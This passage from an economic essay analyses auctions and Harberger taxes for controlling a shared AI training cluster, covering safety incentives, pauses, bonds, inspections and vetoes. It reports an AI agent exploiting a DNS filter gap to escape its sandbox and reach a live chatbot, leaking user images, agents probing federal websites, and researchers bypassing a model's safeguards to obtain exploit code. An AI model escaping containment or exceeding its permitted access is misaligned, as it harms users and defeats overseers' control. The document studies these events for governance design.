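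A larger value deposit can make this worse. Strnad considers a larger deposit for controllers that have hedged all their units and so no longer care enough about the price. These controllers would pay for a shortfall on all 100 million units instead of only the 50 million held by others. He warns that a controller that hadn't hedged would then try too hard to raise the price. Each extra dollar on the unit price would be worth $150 million to that controller but only $100 million to the enterprise, so it would spend $140 million to create $100 million of value. On a training cluster, it might also skip tests.

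### Safety work that no buyer pays for

Neglect needs no bad intent. A controller may simply leave undone whatever doesn't pay, and that depends on who benefits from the work.

Some safety work makes control more valuable to the next holder. A containment system, for example, stops experiments from damaging the cluster and makes its models harder to steal. A Harberger fee takes part of the benefit, as it did with the network upgrade, so it discourages some of this work. A control auction avoids this as long as the unit price is below the price the controller promised.

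Other work protects only outsiders. Suppose the controller could prevent $2 billion of expected harm by spending $100 million to detect customers who use its models to attack hospitals. If the next controller wouldn't pay extra for the detection system, the present one recovers none of the $100 million, even with no fee. The control auction doesn't reward the work either, unless unit holders care about the hospitals or expect to pay for the damage.

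A lot of safety work both raises the value of control and prevents harm elsewhere. For example, a network filter might cost $100 million, add $60 million to the value of control and prevent $1 billion of harm elsewhere. Without a fee, the partners would have to contribute $40 million to get it built. At a 40 percent fee they would have to contribute $64 million, because the controller would keep only $36 million of the added value. Either sum is small compared with the harm, but somebody has to identify the project and agree to pay for it.

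Safety work can also use a large part of the cluster's compute, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* indicates. If similar monitoring reduced the value of a year's control by a fifth, that value would fall from $6 billion to $4.8 billion for the incumbent. At a 40 percent fee, the incumbent would declare $5.4 billion, and its chance of losing the cluster would rise from 40 to 46 percent. A challenger that planned to switch the monitoring off would find that price more attractive than a challenger that planned to keep it.

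### What it costs to stop

Sometimes the safest thing a controller can do is stop work. On the example cluster, a month's halt forgoes $500 million of use, and the controller still owes that month's $200 million share of the $2.4 billion annual fee. An ordinary month leaves it with $300 million after the fee, while a paused month costs it $200 million. The fee doesn't affect the decision to stop, since the controller owes it either way, but it could make a long pause unaffordable for a controller with little cash.

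Suppose a month's pause to repair a safeguard would cost $0.5 billion and remove a 1 percent chance of the $200 billion disaster, preventing $2 billion of expected harm. If the disaster had a one-in-ten chance of being traced to the controller, pausing would save the controller at most $50 million in expected forfeits under the control auction and nothing under the Harberger tax, so a controller that considered only its own finances would not pause.

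OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its top models in September 2026, under ordinary ownership. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) describes an AI agent that was training on a search task on 20 September. OpenAI had meant to confine it to a stored copy of the web. The agent found a gap in the filter on the domain name system, which translates web addresses into numerical addresses, and reached a public chatbot service. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), users' images leaked as a result.

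OpenAI stopped that run first, then halted all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the wider halt came hours after OpenAI disclosed, on 25 September, that its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. It was the company's second halt in three months. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the whole pause from 20 September to 1 October.

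A controller that paused the example cluster for 11 days would forgo about $180 million of use and still owe $72 million of the fee for that period. At the rate of improvement used earlier, the pause would also give a rival that started afresh about 4 percent more effective computing for the same money. OpenAI later said that its own pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. 凤凰网 also reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks, although no accident had prompted the delay. A controller that paused the example cluster for that long would forgo about $690 million of use.

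Neither company faced a challenger that could use a Harberger tax or a control auction to take over its training during the delay. On a shared cluster, a pause could attract such a challenger. If two bidders have identical plans, except that one intends to halt for a month to fix a safeguard, the bidder that won't halt can offer the other unit holders $0.5 billion more, so it wins.

Such disagreements are realistic. The Next Web reports that days before OpenAI slowed down in August, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Anthropic may have been right about its own models, but an auction would favour the less worried bidder either way. OpenAI told the AP that it expects to have to pause again, and a bidder that budgets for future pauses will offer less than one that doesn't.

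### Larger bonds and compulsory insurance

The partners could keep Strnad's deposits for the unit holders and add a separate bond for outsiders. His general formula lets the forfeited amount depend on any outcome, usually the unit price. The new bond could instead depend on whether a court or an independent panel finds that the controller caused harm, and the money could go to the victims. Unlike a DAO, a consortium of governments already relies on courts and officials.

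The bond would still have to be very large. To deter misuse that would earn $20 billion and had a one-in-ten chance of being traced, the partners would need a $200 billion bond. If the bond earned no interest and capital cost 5 percent a year, it would cost the controller $10 billion a year, as much as control could be worth to any challenger in the example. Better tracing would achieve more than a larger bond. If the chance of tracing misuse rose to one in two, a $50 billion bond would deter gains of up to $25 billion, which would take a $250 billion bond at one-in-ten odds. Tamper-resistant records of who used the cluster, and for what, would likely cost far less than the extra $200 billion of capital.

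Compulsory insurance would avoid tying up so much money. If a controller has a 1 percent yearly chance of causing the $200 billion loss, an insurer would have to charge it at least $2 billion a year. A more careful bidder with a 0.1 percent chance would pay at least $200 million. This works like the charge for expected harm discussed earlier, except that the estimate comes from an insurer that loses money if it guesses too low.

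But insurers pay only for harm that somebody traces. If that happens one time in ten, the two premiums fall to $200 million and $20 million, and being careful saves only $180 million instead of $1.8 billion. Insurers would also have very little experience of AI disasters to base their estimates on, and few could pay a $200 billion claim. Governments would probably have to cover the largest losses, which would return much of the risk to the public.

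The partners would need to limit what the insurance covered. A policy that reimbursed a controller for its lost deposits would provide the hedge that Strnad expects to be too expensive. A safer policy would cover the victims' losses and require the controller to pay the first part of any claim, perhaps the first $10 billion. An insurer could then offer a lower premium to a controller that let it inspect the cluster during the year.

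### Inspections and delayed refunds

Handover inspections would most directly address neglect in a controller's final months. Inspectors could record the state of the equipment, staffing and safeguards when a controller arrived, compare it with their state when the controller left, and deduct the cost of repairs from its payment or deposit. A controller that saved $200 million by letting its monitoring deteriorate would gain nothing if restoring it cost $200 million.

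The inspectors shouldn't work for either side of the sale, because a buyer would have reason to exaggerate defects and a seller would have reason to hide them. If a missing safeguard protected only outsiders, both sides might fail to mention it. Inspectors appointed by the partners or by a public authority would have more reason to look for it.

OpenAI published a possible model for such an inspection during its own pause. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Its long-term aim is a safety case, a complete argument from evidence about a system's risks. OpenAI concedes that safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as they are for other dangerous industries, such as aviation and nuclear power.

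The September incident shows why inspectors would need to do more than read the documents. IANS reports that OpenAI had assumed in its safety case that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. An inspector who relied on that document the day before the incident would have approved the run. OpenAI required further red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system, before work could resume. A handover inspection would need similar tests.

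Even a thorough inspection couldn't prove that the outgoing controller hadn't copied a model. Inspectors could examine records of data leaving the cluster, but the controller might have been able to alter them. To prevent this, the partners could have someone else keep the records from the start.

Delaying the refund would help with copies and other harms that come to light slowly. Strnad notes in a footnote that a refund might wait until after later control periods, although his detailed rules settle the deposits at the handover. He ties the delayed refund to the later unit price, so a former controller would pay for its successor's mistakes. For harm to outsiders, the refund should depend on what investigators trace to the controller's own term.

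Holding $50 billion for two extra years would cost about $5 billion at a 5 percent cost of capital. If the money earned 4 percent in government bonds, the cost would fall to about $1 billion. The partners could instead hold back only $5 billion, but with a one-in-ten chance of tracing the harm, that would deter a controller only if it stood to gain less than $0.5 billion.

### Relief during a pause

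Waiving the fee would cut the incumbent's cost of a month's pause from $0.5 billion to $0.3 billion. That might persuade a controller already inclined to stop, but the partners would have to pay at least another $250 million to the one that expects to save only $50 million in forfeits. In that example, preventing $2 billion of expected harm would cost the partners a total of $450 million, including the lost fee.

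Relief would also tempt controllers to pause when nothing was wrong. A controller with little to do between training runs could call the quiet month a safety pause and save $200 million. Another could leave the cluster idle to keep a rival out, without paying the fee. The partners should therefore grant relief only for pauses that have a stated reason and a test for ending them, and that an inspector confirms. OpenAI's conditions in September would have been suitable, since an outside inspector could have checked whether the company had closed the gap and completed the extra tests.

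A confirmed pause should also suspend the controller's time limit and postpone any takeover, or the controller might still lose the cluster for being careful. Challengers could keep making offers during the pause. An 11-day delay would do them little harm, but the partners would need to set a maximum length so that an incumbent couldn't keep extending a pause to keep control.

None of this would compensate the controller for falling behind laboratories outside the partnership. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, have called for common safety standards, partly so that more cautious companies don't fall behind, though 凤凰网 notes that their proposal lacks detail and gives governments no role. Without such standards, even a controller with full fee relief would have a commercial reason to continue a run, and the partners might prefer to hold the power to halt it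 themselves.

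## Which decisions could be kept out of the auction?

The partners could auction only the use of the cluster, meaning what it trains and in what order, and give a separate safety body the final word on who may bid, when a run must stop and what happens to finished models. Strnad's auction allows this because the winner gets just enough extra votes to prevail on questions decided by a simple majority. The partners can protect any other decision by requiring a larger vote.

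The strength of that protection depends on whether the winner's extra votes count in the larger ballots, which Strnad leaves open. Suppose a winner owns 20 percent of the 100 million units and wants to pass a measure that needs two thirds of the votes. If its 60 million extra votes count, it needs a third of the other holders' votes. If they don't, it needs 58 percent of the other holders' votes.

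A two-thirds rule also favors the status quo. This is useful when the controller wants to release a model, because the model remains unreleased if the vote fails. But if halting a run requires two thirds, the run continues when the vote fails. Plan A's controller owns half of the units and could block a halt by itself. A minority of the partners or an outside body therefore has to be able to stop a run, and restarting it should require the two-thirds majority.

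Strnad wants the auction rules to be unchangeable or nearly so, since incumbents could otherwise rewrite them in their own favour. He accepts that this would also prevent improvements, and suggests allowing changes by a very high supermajority, perhaps with deposits from whoever proposes them. Safety standards need revising more often than such a rule would allow. A list of dangerous capabilities that the partners drew up at the founding might be out of date by the second training run. The partners could instead fix the safety body's powers and how its members are chosen, and let the body update its own standards. Bidders would then offer somewhat less for control, because the standards might tighten during their term.

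### How other sensitive assets combine sale with approval

Governments already let private parties agree on a price for some sensitive assets while keeping a say over who buys them or what the buyer does later. A golden share lets its holder veto specified decisions, however little of the company the holder owns. The US government received one in U.S. Steel in 2025, when it allowed Japan's Nippon Steel to buy the firm.

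| Asset | Who must agree | Test | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plant licence | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The buyer is qualified to hold the licence and the transfer is lawful | The public has 20 days after notice to request a hearing, and consent never becomes automatic |
| US business with a foreign buyer | The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, and sometimes the president | The deal doesn't threaten national security | 45 days of review, 45 of investigation, 15 more in extraordinary cases and 15 for the president |
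| U.S. Steel after its sale | The president, through the golden share | The president's own judgement, on a list of decisions such as moving production abroad | Consent is needed before the company acts, and some of the rights lapse after a set time |

The foreign investment timetable totals 120 days, but the count starts only when the committee accepts a filing, and companies that run out of time often withdraw and file again. The committee can also approve a deal with conditions, such as barring the buyer from certain facilities.

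European law has been stricter about golden shares. In June 2002 the EU's Court of Justice upheld Belgium's golden shares in two gas companies and struck down France's in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine. The Belgian government had to object within strict time limits, on energy-supply grounds that a court could review. The French government required investors to get approval in advance and had no precise criteria for giving it. A cluster in Europe might have to meet a similar standard, which would also be sensible elsewhere.

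### Admitting bidders

The nuclear test fits the first of the reserved powers fairly well. A safety body could review whether a bidder has the staff, money and security to run the cluster. If the review began only after a challenger had offered to buy, and lasted 120 days, financing the $6 billion price in the meantime would cost about $100 million at 5 percent a year. The incumbent could also neglect the cluster during those four months if it expected to lose it. Approving bidders in advance would avoid the delay, but anyone trying to form a cartel could use the list of approved bidders to identify potential members.

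Screening changes the right fee for a Harberger tax. The honest rate is the chance of a sale at the holder's true value, which is 40 percent for the incumbent that values control at $6 billion. If a reviewer rejects 30 percent of buyers, for reasons unrelated to what they would pay, the chance falls to 0.7 × 0.4, and the honest rate is 28 percent. Writing *a* for the share of buyers that the reviewer approves, the incumbent's best price becomes, in billions of dollars,

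*p* = 5(1 − *τ*/*a*) + *v*/2.

If the partners forgot to lower the fee from 40 percent, the incumbent would declare $5.1 billion instead of $6 billion, because the reviewer would block some of the buyers that a low price attracts. If the reviewer approved only one buyer in four, the incumbent would do best to declare a price of zero and rely on the reviewer to turn buyers away.

Lowering the fee to 28 percent gives the incumbent a reason to post an honest price again, but it doesn't bring back the blocked sales. Without a reviewer, transfers at the honest price create an expected gain of $800 million a year. A careless reviewer who rejects 30 percent of buyers at random destroys $240 million of that. This is more than the $200 million lost to the holdout problem the tax was supposed to solve, where the incumbent pays no fee and marks up its price.

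A reviewer is worth having if it rejects dangerous buyers but few safe ones. Suppose three in ten challengers would each cause $2.5 billion more harm than the incumbent, regardless of how much they would pay. Without review, the expected gain from transfers is $500 million a year, net of harm. A reviewer that rejected all the dangerous challengers and no others would raise that to $560 million. But if it also rejected more than about one in nine of the safe challengers, the partners would be better off without it.

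If each dangerous challenger would cause an extra $10 billion of harm, unreviewed transfers would lose $400 million a year on average, and even a reviewer that rejected everyone would do better. Screening is therefore best reserved for dangers of that size, although these are also the dangers for which a reviewer has the least evidence.

Screening bidders in a control auction reduces competition. In the earlier calculation with five bidders, the other unit holders received $6.7 billion on average. If a reviewer had a 30 percent chance of rejecting each bidder, that average would fall to about $5.3 billion. Roughly half of the difference is value lost because the reviewer sometimes rejects the best plan, and the rest goes to the winner, which faces fewer rivals.

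Every veto also restores some of the discretion that both mechanisms were meant to remove. An incumbent that can't outbid a challenger can still try to persuade the reviewer that the challenger is unsafe, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the reviewer believed it. Written reasons, a deadline and an appeal would help, but they wouldn't settle what should happen if the reviewer misses the deadline. Treating silence as approval keeps the market open, but it would be hard to defend if the applicant turned out to be dangerous, so the partners might prefer to treat silence as refusal and let the applicant appeal at once.

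### Halting a run

A golden share is a better model for halts, because the danger appears after the controller has taken over. The safety body could hold one special unit that lets it stop a run and prevent a restart without its consent. It might stop runs too readily because it would bear none of the cost, which is $500 million a month in the example, whereas a controller that considers only its own finances stops too rarely. To limit unnecessary halts, an order could lapse after two weeks unless the body publishes its reasons and names the test that would end the halt. A mistaken order would then cost about $230 million. A third of the partners could also have the power to extend a halt if the body lets it end too early.

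Halts also interfere with the deposits. Plan A's controller promised a unit price of $650. If a halt leaves the price at $600 when the controller's term ends, the controller forfeits $2.5 billion because of a decision it didn't make. But if the partners excused every controller whose run was halted, a failing controller would have a reason to provoke a halt. The partners could excuse only controllers whose conduct didn't cause the halt, but somebody would have to judge that too.

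The people who order halts would hold valuable information. An order that cut the unit price by $50 would remove $5 billion of market value, and anyone who knew of it a day early could make a very large profit by selling units short. Members of the safety body and their staff should therefore not trade the units at all.

### Releasing or holding a model

A decision to withhold a finished model comes when the controller has the most to lose. In the earlier example, a nine-month run produces a model worth $9 billion to the controller. If bidders expect the safety body to withhold three models in ten, the run is worth $6.3 billion to them on average, so they will bid less. Refusing the plan before training begins would waste much less, but the safety body would then know little about what the model could do. The safety body could decide in stages, approving the plan first, testing checkpoints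 during the run and deciding on release at the end.

The last decision can give access to some users and not others. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of vetted organisations for defensive security work. A safety body could likewise approve a model for a few users and widen access as evidence came in.

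To enforce such limits, the body would need to hold the model weights itself. Strnad describes a common arrangement in which a Swiss foundation has legal control of a DAO's treasury. The foundation usually follows the token holders' votes but can veto spending. A safety body could hold the weights in the same way and let the controller serve customers from machines that the body supervises. This would also make it harder for a departing controller to take copies. The drawback is that keeping the weights in a known place would make them easier for thieves or the host country's government to target.

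### Who pays the safety body

The fee is a bad source of money for the safety body because the body could lose income by rejecting buyers. At a 40 percent fee, the incumbent pays $2.4 billion a year. Suppose the body receives 5 percent of that, or $120 million. If it starts to reject 30 percent of buyers and the partners lower the fee to the new honest rate, its income falls by 30 percent, to $84 million.

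It would be worse if the body could also set the fee. Revenue in the example is highest at a rate of 80 percent, which brings in $3.2 billion. At that rate, the incumbent would declare only $4 billion, and the expected loss from control in the wrong hands would be $200 million, the same as with no fee. The incumbent would also keep only 20 cents of each dollar it added to the cluster's value.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its costs from the companies it regulates, but Congress sets its budget, so approving a rich buyer doesn't bring it more money. The partners could similarly fix the safety body's budget for several years and make up any shortfall themselves. They would still share the rest of the fee revenue, which gives them a reason to favor high bidders. They therefore shouldn't be able to dismiss the body's members for refusing one.

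### When a government steps in

A government with jurisdiction over the cluster or its models may overrule whatever the partners agree. Three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order didn't give specific details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

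According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who got around Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. But a senior official thought the company's reaction to the concerns had led to the controls, according to Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). The two sides had no agreed test for how serious a bypass must be before a government acts.

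Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June he allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, in a letter quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the letter left Fable 5 restricted, and calls the arrangement part of an ad hoc regulatory regime. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to conditions that, according to DW, included proactively detecting and addressing security risks. Access returned the next day. Anthropic's new filter blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

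The order's legal basis was uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had not previously treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Three of the department's advisory opinions had also held that using software remotely is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's letter to Lutnick of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), said that the action raised important questions for American AI more broadly.

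This order concerned one company's finished models, so it is only indirect evidence about a shared cluster. But a multinational partnership would employ people from every member state, most of whom would be foreigners to the host government. If a similar order stopped all work on the example cluster for the same 19 days, the controller would lose about $310 million worth of use and still owe $125 million of the fee.

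The threat of such orders would also affect the bidding. An organisation on good terms with the host government has less to fear from them, so it can offer more. An incumbent from the host country might count on the government to keep foreign buyers out. If it valued control at $6 billion and expected the government to block half of its challengers, it would declare a price of $4 billion at a 40 percent fee.

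There is a case for emergency powers, because a 120-day review would have been useless if the bypass had been as dangerous as officials feared. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gives some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, though it finds no precedent for a worldwide restriction on those grounds. Anthropic itself believes that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The partners could ask the host government to promise in the founding treaty that any restriction will come with written reasons and an expiry date, and will treat all members equally. The government would probably insist on an exception for emergencies, and bidders would bid less because of it.

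### What shares, votes and experts do better

The June episode strengthens the case for fixed treaty shares, which guarantee each member an amount of time that nobody can buy. Fried's *Who Governs the Machine?* quotes a French government advisory council that called the suspension "the materialization of the kill switch". Abecassis and colleagues had warned in 2025 that countries which import their AI systems could lose access to them, and wanted a partnership to guarantee that access. A member that joined to secure access gains little from a mechanism that can sell control to someone else.

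Taking turns gives partners certainty, but it produces less value than always choosing the partner who values control most. If four partners each value a year of control at anything up to $10 billion, taking turns produces $5 billion a year on average, compared with $8 billion for always choosing the highest value. Voluntary swaps could recover part of the difference. Abecassis and colleagues point out that the cost of running a model grows with the number of users, but the cost of training it doesn't. This makes shares a natural way to divide the hours for running models, which are easy to split. If every member receives the finished model, it matters less who directed the training.

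Weighted voting gives each partner votes in proportion to its contribution or population. It works best when members share a danger that none would pay to prevent alone. In the earlier example, a sale to the $7 billion challenger would expose each of five governments to an extra $500 million of expected harm. The new controller would declare $6.5 billion, raising the annual fee by $200 million, which would give each government an extra $40 million if they share it equally. Each government has reason to let another pay to stop the sale in an auction, but if they block it by vote, each gives up only the $40 million in extra fees, far less than the harm it avoids.

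Strnad's main theoretical objection to voting is that it can be unstable when there are several options. Suppose three partners with equal votes must choose between a language model, a science model and a cyber-defence model. The first ranks them in that order, the second prefers science, then defence, then language, and the third prefers defence, then language, then science. Language beats science, science beats defence, and defence beats language, each by two votes to one, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. Strnad also cites a theorem that, with three or more options and no restriction on people's preferences, only a dictatorship always gives voters reason to vote sincerely.

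Neither problem arises when a vote has only two options. Halting a run and releasing a model are usually yes-or-no decisions, so voting is better suited to the reserved powers than to choosing what the cluster trains.

Expert reviewers can recognise value that no buyer would pay for. Panels of researchers have long allocated time on telescopes and scientific supercomputers. In the earlier example, a public institute with $3 billion to spend loses the cluster to a challenger, and society gets $4 billion of value instead of $9 billion. The auction always chooses the wrong project in this case, but a panel that estimated each project's social value with an error whose standard deviation is $2 billion would do so only about 4 percent of the time.

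Panels are much less reliable when the projects are close in value. If the true difference were $1 billion, the same panel would choose wrongly 36 percent of the time. Many people who understand frontier training also work for likely bidders, so their errors might favor their employers. A panel could therefore rule out the projects that are clearly worse for the public and leave the partners to choose among the rest by auctioning control.
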